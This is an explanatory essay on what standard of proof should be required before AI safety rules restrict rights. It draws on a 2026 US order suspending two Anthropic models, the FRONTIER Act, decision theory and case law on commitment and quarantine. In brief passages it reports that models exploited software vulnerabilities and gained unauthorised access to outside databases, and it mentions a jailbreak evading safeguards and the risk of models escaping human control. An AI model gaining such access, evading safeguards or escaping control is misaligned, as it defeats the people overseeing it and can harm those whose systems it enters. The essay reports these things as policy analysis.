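# What evidence should be required before AI safety rules restrict individual rights

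## AI safety rules that restrict rights, and how law measures proof

Preventive coercion restricts someone to stop a future harm, whereas punishment responds to a past one. Governments have practised it for centuries. Health officers quarantine travellers who may carry a disease, and courts confine patients whom psychiatrists expect to hurt somebody. In recent years legislators and officials have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. Their rules limit what people may publish, own, use or keep private, and aim to prevent disasters that no AI system has yet caused. The difficulty in all these fields is evidence, because nobody can prove, as a prosecutor can prove a theft, that an outbreak, an assault or a cyberattack would have happened without the restriction.

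The problem became practical for AI on 12 June 2026, when the US government sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter ordered it to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, and calls the order unprecedented.

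Officials cited national security in the letter but gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says they had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported the same ground. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and replied that it turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access, and customers had little to check its claim against. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next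 day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Outsiders still cannot tell from these events whether the order was a sensible precaution or a false positive, meaning a restriction on something that would have done no harm.

### Whom the rules burden

Most AI safety rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, drafters usually use computing power instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would cover general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus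 in Congress on AI rules of any kind.

Developers carry most of the burden so far. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit by an outside firm, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). An executive order by President Trump in June 2026 set up a voluntary federal framework for examining models before release. The FRONTIER Act would set duties according to a developer's size. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion would also have to open its unredacted records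 to a licensed inspector, who would report at least every six months. The most severe measure is shutdown. The FRONTIER Act includes a power of that sort, and a separate bill would give one to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

People who publish model weights and research are a smaller group with a different complaint. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's output, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification" of a model. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model's capabilities and risks, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An emergency order under the same bill would by default also cover altered versions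 of the model and bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. An order that named only the company could therefore suspend the work of a university laboratory helping it adapt the model. A rule against publishing research, such as instructions for removing a model's safeguards, would restrict people who have never trained a frontier model.

AI safety rules may target owners of computing power because they have information that regulators lack. A cloud provider knows how much computation a customer has bought, so a government looking for large training runs may require the provider to register its chips, report big jobs or turn away certain customers. Such a rule limits what the owner may do with its property and exposes the customers' business to the state.

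Ordinary users can face identity checks, monitoring and loss of access, usually through the companies that serve them. The June directive went to one company, but all users of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need controls to establish users' nationality. Companies can also impose monitoring themselves. Anthropic had chosen to require 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study jailbreaks and shut them down, and users' conversations stay on file just as long as they would under a statute requiring the same retention. Counting only the parties a rule addresses will therefore understate how many people it restricts.

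### General rules and individual orders

A general rule restricts everyone in a class and is justified by general facts, such as crash figures for a speed limit. An individual order restricts one named person, firm or model and needs facts about that target. For example, an official has to know something about a driver to suspend that driver's licence.

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce write regulations for all large developers, after publishing drafts and taking public comments. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a single developer's model, in an order that names the developer and the model and describes "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the danger.

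Any rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and its defenders need only argue that the threshold is reasonable for the class as a whole. An official who issues an order against an individual model can't defend it by showing that such orders are usually right, because the official must be right about that model. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act if evidence showed that smaller models had become dangerous.

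The June directive combined an individual order with a general rule. It was an individual order against Anthropic because it named one firm and two models. For the people it shut out, it worked as a general rule because it excluded foreign nationals as a class without a finding about any of them. Evidence of a jailbreak in Fable 5 concerns the model and has no bearing on whether a particular Canadian engineer would have used the jailbreak.

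### How sure, and who checks

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. American law has five standards in common use.

| Standard of proof | What the decision-maker must think | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, beyond a hunch, point to wrongdoing | An officer stops and questions a man who has tried the doors of six parked cars |
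| Probable cause | There are fair grounds to believe it, though it may prove wrong | A judge signs a warrant to search a garage after a neighbour saw stolen bicycles go in |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | A driver pays for a dented car because jurors think it slightly likelier than not that she ran the light |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | A state commits a patient to a mental hospital against his will |
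| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains on any element of the crime | A jury convicts a man of burglary |

Reasonable suspicion and probable cause govern what police may do before trial. The other three standards apply at trial, and judges explain them to jurors in words close to those in the table. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii defines preponderance as "more probably true than not true". The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, an instruction for federal juries in the western states, requires a "firm belief or conviction" that the claim is highly probable. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *In re Winship* (1970), traced the demand for a higher degree of persuasion in criminal cases to ancient times, and the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" to about 1798.

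Each step down the table, towards the more demanding standards, moves the risk of a mistake from the individual to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that this is the main reason for choosing one standard over another, though it conceded that it knew of no direct studies of how jurors understand the differences. Preponderance is the default in civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, the Court listed three exceptions. A statute or the Constitution may require a higher standard, and so may rare cases of "unusual coercive action" by the government against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

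A standard of review sets how closely a court checks a law or order that someone else has already made. When a law restricts a right, American judges choose among three levels. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient, they uphold a law that has some reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a substantial connection to it. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling aim and must show that it chose the least restrictive alternative, the mildest measure that would still achieve that aim. The standard of review usually determines how much evidence a general rule needs, since a legislature does not have to prove its case to a jury before passing a law.

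Individual orders are subject to both kinds of standard, and the FRONTIER Act illustrates how much the second, the court's standard of review, can matter. A developer who contests an emergency order would get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The drafters did not define that phrase, and it matches none of the five standards in the table. If the order became final and the developer went to court, the judge could set it aside only as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought the model was probably harmless would therefore still have to uphold the order if the Secretary had reasoned sensibly from the record and followed the law. Requiring "clear and convincing evidence" in such a statute might add little protection if the court's review stayed this deferential.

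### Why the lack of precedent matters

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious harmful act without human oversight, or escaping human control. No frontier model has yet caused harm on that scale in any of these ways. Officials therefore lack the figure that prevention usually relies on, the base rate, which is how common the harm is in the group a case comes from. Health officers can calculate that rate for an infection by counting how many exposed people fell ill, but there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate one for a given type of AI model.

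A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose developers have released thirty similar models without a catastrophe. If each release had a probability p of causing one, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^30. That chance stays above 5 per cent for any p up to about 9.5 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, thirty safe releases rule out only rates above roughly one in ten. The true rate could be one in eleven or one in a million. Even this limit assumes that the thirty models were alike, but the model that worries officials is normally the newest and most capable.

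Officials do have evidence of lesser harms and of what models can do. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These risks were hypothetical not long ago. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. California's law is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by making developers disclose the evidence they hold. The hardest factual question in the field is how far smaller incidents support forecasts of larger ones.

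### Five questions for any preventive regime

Quarantine, psychiatric commitment and the control of AI models differ in almost everything else, but the same five questions can be put to each:

- What must the state prove?
- How strongly must it prove it?
- With what kind of evidence?
- To whom?
- Before the restriction begins, or afterwards?

The effect of a standard of proof depends on what the state must prove. A person can be quite certain of a small risk. Someone who sees one cartridge loaded into a six-chambered revolver and the cylinder spun knows beyond reasonable doubt that the next pull of the trigger has a one-in-six chance of firing a shot. A statute that requires proof of a "risk" may therefore set a demanding standard of proof and still permit a restriction where the harm itself is unlikely. A statute that requires proof that the harm will probably happen is far harder to satisfy,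 even at a lower standard. The FRONTIER Act requires proof only of a risk, and its only measure of how large that risk must be is "foreseeable and material".

The kind of evidence available about AI depends heavily on who holds it. Developers have the test results and usage logs, so the state often needs information from the party it means to restrict. Officials may hold intelligence that they will not show to anyone outside government. Either side can therefore leave the other, and the public, arguing about evidence they have not seen.

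Based on the facts Anthropic published, the June directive falls short on most of these questions. Officials told the company in general terms that national security was at stake, but not what they had to prove or how firmly they had proved it. They gave their evidence orally. The department that sent the order also reviewed it. The restriction took effect first, and the review ended eighteen days later. In the same statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Any such statute would have to specify how much proof is required.

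## How high the standard of proof should be

Anyone with the power to restrict people before a harm occurs may restrict someone who would have done no harm, or leave alone someone who then causes it. A higher standard of proof spares more harmless people but also leaves more dangerous people unrestricted. In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan proposed using decision theory to set the standard. In decision theory, a person compares options by considering how bad each possible outcome would be and how probable it is.

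### The costs of the two errors

Let C stand for the cost of wrongly restricting someone, H for the cost of wrongly failing to restrict, and p for the probability that the harm will happen unless the state acts. Restricting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × H. The official should restrict when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the threshold:

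p > C / (C + H)

Kaplan stated the rule for criminal trials, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* derives it in the same way. In the rule, C is the harm of convicting an innocent person and H is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Only the ratio of C to H matters, so neither harm needs an absolute value.

If a wrongful restriction is as bad as a wrongful failure to restrict, the threshold is 0.5, the preponderance standard of ordinary civil suits. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ten-to-one ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If the harm is 1,000 times worse than the restriction, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and an official would be right to restrict a thousand people even if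 only one of them would have done the harm.

Blackstone's ratio compares how bad wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are, but does not predict how often each will happen. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.91 may still produce far more or far fewer than ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, depending on how many innocent people prosecutors charge and how good the evidence is. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) reviews a long dispute in which scholars confused how bad the mistakes are with how often they happen.

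Kaplan's version also leaves out the value of correct decisions, as the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe pointed out in 1971. This matters more for prevention than for punishment. A thief who goes to prison has, at least in theory, deserved it, but even a correct quarantine harms a traveller who has done nothing wrong. The formula still works if C and H each measure a difference in harm. C becomes the harm of restricting a harmless person minus the harm of leaving that person alone. H becomes the harm of leaving a dangerous person free minus the harm that remains when that person is restricted, including the harm of the restriction itself.

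Counting the value of correct verdicts can move the threshold a long way. Jellema uses an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gave a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. C is then 10 and H is 2, so the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.83. Other scholars kept Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio but made different, equally defensible guesses about the value of correct verdicts, and their thresholds ranged from 0.55 to 0.95.

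People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked former mental patients and psychiatrists to compare using restraints on a patient who did not need them with failing to use them on a patient who did. The median former patient thought one needless use was as bad as 141 failures, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless uses. Under Kaplan's formula, the former patients' answer gives a threshold of 99 per cent and the psychiatrists' answer gives 12.5 per cent.

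Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus to measure, and suggests assigning plausible weights to the possible errors, seeing what threshold they produce, and revising them if it looks unreasonable. He tries this on an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years of treatment. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, and gets a threshold of about 10 per cent. He finds that far too low, so he treats the two errors as nearly equally bad and gets about 50 per cent. A critic could fairly reply that he adjusted the weights until they gave the answer he wanted. Even so, anyone who proposes a threshold this way has to reveal the value judgement behind it.

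It also shows that one standard cannot suit every restriction. Using Kaplan's simpler formula, Jellema calculates a standard of proof of 9 per cent for a three-day commitment that might prevent a killing and 91 per cent for a two-year commitment that might prevent a minor assault. By the same reasoning, a statute that let officials suspend an AI model for a few days or ban it permanently would need to require more proof for the ban.

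### Tribe's case against numbers in trials

In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe argued that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated the value of mathematics, both for jurors deciding a case and for lawmakers designing the rules of trials. He worried that jurors who could not follow a calculation would tend to trust it too much.

One of his examples is the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer accused of writing a treasonous document. A prosecution witness had found four coincidences among the first and last letters of 13 repeated words. He put the chance of each at 0.2 and multiplied to get 0.0016. That is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts, but the witness had many more letters to choose from, so the true chance was well over a hundred times greater. The judges convicted Dreyfus, and counsel on both sides later said that they had not understood a word of the testimony.

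The other example is *People v. Collins* (1968), a California robbery case. Witnesses had seen a blonde woman with a ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache, and police arrested a couple who roughly fitted that description. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, had a mathematics instructor explain that independent probabilities can be multiplied, and told the jury that there was one chance in twelve million that the couple were innocent. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The prosecutor had invented the individual probabilities, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. He had also ignored the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken, and had confused the chance that a random couple would fit the description with the chance that a couple who fit it were innocent.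 If one couple in twelve million fits the description and there are 24 million couples, about two will fit, and a matching couple has roughly an even chance of being innocent.

Officials forecasting an AI disaster can repeat the prosecutor's errors. They might multiply the chances that a user gets past a model's safeguards, that the model's instructions work and that nobody intervenes. The result is unreliable if those chances are guesses or if the steps depend on one another.

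Tribe also argued that the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers, a phrase quoted in LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013), tends to "dwarf" evidence that can't be quantified. He thought that putting a figure on reasonable doubt would damage what the standard stands for, because the state would be telling jurors how much risk of convicting an innocent person it accepts. Kaplan had already noted that an instruction to convict above a probability of 0.995 would sound like permission to get one case in 200 wrong.

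This last objection is somewhat weaker when the question is about the future. Jurors can believe that a defendant robbed a shop without thinking about percentages, but a finding that someone is dangerous is a forecast, and Jellema points out that the experts who advise courts on dangerousness often use numbers already. Tribe's warning about misplaced trust still applies, perhaps more strongly, because a court has to act on a forecast that someone will be violent within ten years before anyone can check it.

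### The balance in Mathews and Addington

American courts weigh the same costs without the algebra. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute about stopping a man's disability benefits, the Supreme Court held that judges should decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by considering three things, which McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, lists:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the state's procedure will produce a wrong decision
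- the state's interest in using that procedure

The private interest corresponds roughly to C and the state's interest to H. Unlike Kaplan, the Court did not specify how to combine them.

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied this kind of balancing to a standard of proof in *Addington v. Texas*. Police had arrested Frank Addington in December 1975 for threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. At a six-day trial the state presented evidence of delusions, threats against his parents and assaults during earlier hospital stays. Two psychiatrists testified that he had schizophrenia and was probably dangerous. Addington conceded the illness but disputed the danger. He asked for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the judge told jurors to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and they found against him.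 A state appeals court agreed with Addington about the standard. The Texas Supreme Court then restored the commitment, holding that a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore had all three trial standards to consider.

The justices rejected preponderance because it divides the risk of error equally between the two sides, and they reasoned that a mistake could hurt the individual much more than it could hurt the state. Texas also had no interest in confining people who were neither ill nor dangerous, so it was unclear what the state gained from a standard that would confine more of them. The Court worried that jurors might commit someone over a few episodes of odd behaviour, and thought a heavier burden would show them how serious the decision was. In Kaplan's terms, C was larger than H, so the threshold had to be above 0.5.

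The Court then declined to require the criminal standard, partly because the state was not punishing Addington. The Court also reasoned that doctors, relatives and periodic reviews could correct a mistaken commitment, which makes C smaller than for a wrongful conviction. Releasing a seriously ill person who needs treatment harms that person too, which makes H larger. The justices added that courts had historically reserved proof beyond reasonable doubt for criminal cases, and that using it more widely might weaken its moral force there.

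The Court's remaining reason for rejecting proof beyond reasonable doubt was that a criminal trial deals with "specific, knowable facts", whereas a psychiatrist works largely from impressions. It doubted that a state could ever prove to that standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, and it did not want a rule that would block treatment for many people who needed it. It set clear and convincing evidence as the constitutional minimum and left states free to demand more.

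The formula does not support that last step. Weak evidence changes neither C nor H. It keeps p low or uncertain, so the state should lose more often. Six years before *Addington*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite conclusion in *In Re John Ballay* (1973), treating the uncertainty of predictions of danger as a reason for a stringent burden of proof. *Clear but Unconvincing* (Rein, 2021) argues that the Supreme Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left experts and legislatures to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion.

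The Court's footnotes also weaken its claim that the criminal standard would be unworkable. They list eight states whose statutes already required proof beyond reasonable doubt for commitment, and several more where courts had imposed it. The justices answered only that some states' use of the standard did not prove that all states needed it.

The Court relaxed the standard of proof for a system in which patients had a right to treatment, regular review and release once they were no longer dangerous. A researcher whom the state forbids to publish would have no comparable protections unless the statute provided them. This weakens the argument that the standard should also be relaxed for AI because nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model will cause a catastrophe.

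Judges who balance the same interests can also disagree about how much weight each deserves. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could permanently end parents' rights over their children. The dissenters used the same method but gave the children's interests more weight, and concluded that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

### What judges take the standards to mean

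In 1981 McCauliff sent all federal judges a questionnaire asking what probability, from zero to 100 per cent, each of nine legal phrases suggested to them, and 195 judges completed it. The table gives their average answers for the five usual standards. The last column uses Kaplan's formula to convert each average back into a cost ratio, C divided by H.

| Standard of proof | Judges' average | Implied cost of wrongful restriction, if wrongful failure to restrict costs 1 |
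|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 29.59% | 0.4 |
| Probable cause | 44.52% | 0.8 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55.33% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 74.99% | 3.0 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.28% | 9.3 |

The judges' average for reasonable doubt is close to Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. On their figures, the *Addington* standard fits cases where wrongly confining someone is about three times as bad as wrongly releasing someone.

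The judges' answers varied widely around these averages. Twenty-one judges put reasonable doubt at 100 per cent, although the New York federal judge Jack Weinstein had observed that no jury could convict anyone at that level. When Weinstein polled his own colleagues a few years earlier, their figures for the same standard ran from 76 to 95 per cent. One of McCauliff's respondents gave no figure for reasonable suspicion because he had never heard of it, and the respondents as a group gave "preponderance of the evidence" a higher average than "more probable than not", although the two mean the same thing.

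The answers came from judges who were willing to fill in a form and had no actual case in front of them, and many thought the exercise pointless. Some objected that they did not think in percentages, or that the meaning of a phrase changes with the type of case. Judicature's *Legal Standards by the Numbers* quotes a dissenting judge in a different dispute who called attempts to quantify reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold". A sharper criticism came from one of McCauliff's judges, who said that a percentage is only a "multiplier" and that the judge does not know what the "multiplicand" should be, which in effect means that p is of little use without H.

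### How large a risk, and how sure

A claim about the past can be judged with one number, how sure jurors are that the event happened. A prediction needs two numbers, the level of risk and the confidence that the risk is that high. The psychologist John Monahan and the law professor David Wexler drew this distinction for commitment hearings in *A Definite Maybe* (1978), which the Supreme Court cited in *Addington*. In the revolver example described earlier, we can be very confident that the risk is modest, while a psychiatrist may predict a large risk with little confidence.

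*Addington* set how confident a court must be that a person is dangerous, but left the states to decide how much risk counts as dangerous. Most states define that risk in words rather than numbers. California adopted the phrase "dangerous to self or others" in 1969, according to *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, and most states followed, while others refer to the "likelihood" of serious harm. Judges interpret such words very differently. Jellema cites a study that asked judges how probable violence must be to justify a short involuntary commitment, and their answers ranged from 1 to 56 per cent.

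In an abstract that Blackman (2012) posted, Fredrick Vars, a law professor at the University of Alabama, asked whether a 1 per cent chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. It could, if the law counts a 1 per cent risk as dangerous and the state proves that risk convincingly. In *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness* (2012), Vars argues that the Constitution requires courts to set the standard of proof and the definition of "dangerous" together. Using assumptions favourable to the government, he calculated a minimum risk for the civil commitment of sex offenders and found that only one of the twenty jurisdictions with commitment laws required anything close to it.

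The protection a law gives depends on both the standard of proof and the level of risk that must be proved. Suppose one law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, taken as 90 per cent certainty, that a person poses at least a 10 per cent risk of harm. If the finding is wrong, the risk might be nil, so a case that only just meets the standard guarantees an overall probability of harm of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. Another law requires a preponderance of the evidence, taken as 55 per cent certainty, that the risk is at least 50 per cent, which guarantees an overall probability of 27.5 per cent. The first law has the higher standard of proof but lets the state confine people on a third of the proven danger. For clear and convincing evidence, taken as 75 per cent certainty, to guarantee an overall probability of one half, the law would have to require a risk of at least two in three.

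Suppose two forecasts each put the risk that a patient will become violent at 10 per cent. One rests on 1,000 similar patients, of whom 100 became violent, and the other on a doctor's guess after a short interview. A strict decision theorist may say that the probability and the confidence in it should be combined into one overall probability, so the forecasts should be treated identically if 10 per cent is the official's best estimate in both cases. But the guess is more likely to change with more evidence, which can be a reason to wait. The patient can also challenge the count by showing that the 1,000 people were not like him, whereas he can do little about a hunch. Jellema notes that several legal systems have accepted a separate standard for confidence in the estimate. Such a standard would have most effect on forecasts about frontier AI, where officials may name a risk of 2 per cent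 without any group of past cases to base it on.

### When the harm has no upper limit

In Kaplan's formula, a larger harm, H, lowers the probability threshold for acting. If the harm is a million times worse than the restriction, officials should act on a probability of about one in a million. If H grows without limit, as it may for someone considering human extinction, the threshold approaches zero, and any nonzero probability of harm justifies the restriction.

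At that point the standard of proof no longer protects anyone. Thirty safe releases, as calculated earlier, rule out only catastrophe rates above roughly one in ten. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and ruling out one in a million would take about three million. The state would formally carry the burden of proof but could meet it by describing a disaster that nobody can exclude, so in practice the developer would have to prove safety.

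The dispute would also move from how likely the disaster is to how bad it would be. Once H is large, doubling it halves the evidence that officials need, and it is much easier to imagine a worse disaster than to find evidence that one is coming. Opponents who believe that a ban would delay cures for major diseases, or give a hostile government a decisive advantage, can make C enormous too. If both H and C are unlimited, the formula gives no answer.

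The courts' version has the same weakness. The *Addington* Court protected the individual because a mistake could injure him far more than it could injure the state. If failing to restrict someone might kill millions, the same reasoning supports putting most of the risk of error on the individual. Officials could cap H, or insist on some minimum probability however bad the harm, but neither limit follows from weighing the two errors. Jellema balked at detaining people on a 10 per cent chance of violence, a threshold that came from treating the failure to detain a violent person as only ten times worse than the detention of a harmless one.

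## What proof epidemic rules and quarantine orders need

Preventive coercion by health officials includes both general rules, such as vaccination requirements, and individual orders, such as one confining a returning traveller. Judges have often upheld the rules on thin or disputed evidence. Judges and legislators have usually wanted much more evidence before officials confine a named person for long.

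### A five-dollar fine for refusing a vaccine

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years to get a free vaccination. State law allowed a board to do this whenever, in its own opinion, public health or safety required it. Adults who refused had to pay five dollars. Henning Jacobson, a local pastor, refused, and the authorities prosecuted him.

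According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), prosecutors showed only that the Cambridge board of health had made the vaccination rule, that its chairman had offered Jacobson the vaccine, and that Jacobson had declined. Jacobson offered to prove a long list of facts in his defence, but the judge excluded them all as immaterial and told jurors they could convict if they were satisfied of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The strictest standard of proof in American law therefore applied only to whether Jacobson had refused, and nobody had to prove to any standard that vaccination worked or that Cambridge needed it.

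On appeal, Jacobson's lawyers argued that 34 states had no compulsory vaccination law and suffered no more smallpox than the others. They added that an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill and that his son had also reacted badly. The state's lawyers replied that judges may not hear conflicting experts on whether vaccination in general is effective or harmful, and that only the legislature could decide whether the critics or most of the medical profession were right.

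The Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that judges may strike down a health law only if it has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invades constitutional rights. He reasoned that lawmakers knew some doctors opposed vaccination and could choose between the two medical views. He also quoted a New York court's view that a common belief "may be acted upon without proof". Under this test, a challenger cannot defeat a health law merely by showing that the science is disputed.

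The Court left open whether a particular person might be medically unfit for vaccination. It upheld the law for an adult who was "a fit subject of vaccination", and Massachusetts's own lawyers accepted that a special medical reason could be a defence. Jacobson had described past reactions, but he had not offered to prove that he was medically unfit in 1902. The Court was therefore prepared to hear evidence about an individual's medical condition, although it refused to hear evidence about vaccines in general.

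Judges later extended *Jacobson* to measures much harsher than a small fine. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, on the ground that she was "feeble-minded" and would have children like herself. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited only *Jacobson* in support. Historians have since shown that the evidence about Buck and her family was largely false. The Court had applied a test designed for general rules, under which judges barely examine the facts, to an irreversible order against one person.

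### The Chinatown quarantine

Five years before *Jacobson*, a federal judge in San Francisco showed that courts can examine a health measure closely without settling the science. On 29 May 1900 the city's board of health closed off 12 blocks of Chinatown. It reported nine deaths from bubonic plague, which its doctors had confirmed with microscopes and animal tests. Jew Ho, a grocer whose customers could no longer reach his shop, sued on behalf of more than 10,000 Chinese residents. The city argued that the board's findings were final and no court could review them.

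Morrow (1900), in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, rejected that argument and held the quarantine unlawful. He said courts would give officials the widest discretion in a great calamity, but that the court had to decide whether this measure suited its purpose. Officials normally quarantine the house where someone has fallen ill, to confine the disease to as few people as possible. Here they had shut in about 10,000 people, including people from blocks where the disease had not appeared, and let them mix freely. Morrow reasoned that if plague was present, the quarantine would help it spread.

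The officials had also drawn the quarantine line behind certain buildings to leave out occupants who were not Chinese. They said Chinese residents might infect one another, but Morrow did not think this justified the choice. When asked whether Jew Ho himself had ever been exposed, the city said it had no information. Morrow accepted that officials could hardly know this about each of 10,000 people, but he still considered the lack of information a weakness in their case.

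Plague was in the city, and it killed more than a hundred people by 1904. One of Jew Ho's witnesses, a doctor, had sworn, wrongly, that the nine deaths could not have been plague because hundreds of cases would have followed. His mistake does not undermine the ruling, because Morrow had tested the quarantine against the board's own account of the danger. A judge with no medical training can check whether a measure makes sense on the officials' own evidence, even when the experts disagree.

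New York's highest court had taken a similar view of confinement in *In re Smith* (1895), which Morrow quoted. Health officers had quarantined people for refusing a smallpox vaccine, with no reason to think they had been exposed to the disease. The court held that officials must show facts that justify a quarantine. Under *Jacobson* and *Smith* together, officials could fine a person for refusing a vaccine without any proof about him in particular, but they needed evidence of exposure to confine him.

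### The COVID-19 rulings

In May 2020 a church in southern California asked the Supreme Court to suspend a state order that capped attendance at worship at 25 per cent of a building's capacity, up to 100 people. The Court refused by five votes to four in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*. Chief Justice John Roberts, citing *Jacobson*, wrote that officials need especially broad latitude when the science is uncertain, and that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. He noted that California had put similar or stricter limits on concerts, films and lectures, where people also sit close together for a long time.

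Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court blocked New York's limits of 10 worshippers in its worst-affected zones and 25 in the next worst, again by five votes to four. The justices conceded that they were not public health experts, but wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten". Shops classed as essential could admit unlimited customers, so the majority found that the state was treating worship worse than comparable activities. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which required New York to show that nothing milder would work. The majority saw no evidence that the churches and synagogues in the case had spread the virus. Nearly all the diocese's affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and the majority pointed out that the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

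New York's limits were much tighter than the California limits the Court had considered in May, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett had since replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts. The evidence about the virus had not become more favourable to the churches. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, relied on medical opinion that people catch it more easily when they spend a long time indoors, close together, talking and singing. The majority answered that New York had to justify treating shops differently from churches.

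The side with the burden of proof could still lose for lack of information. In February 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court lifted California's total ban on indoor worship but left a ban on singing in place. Justice Barrett explained that the burden would have moved to the state only if the churches had shown that the singing ban did not apply equally to everyone, and they had not.

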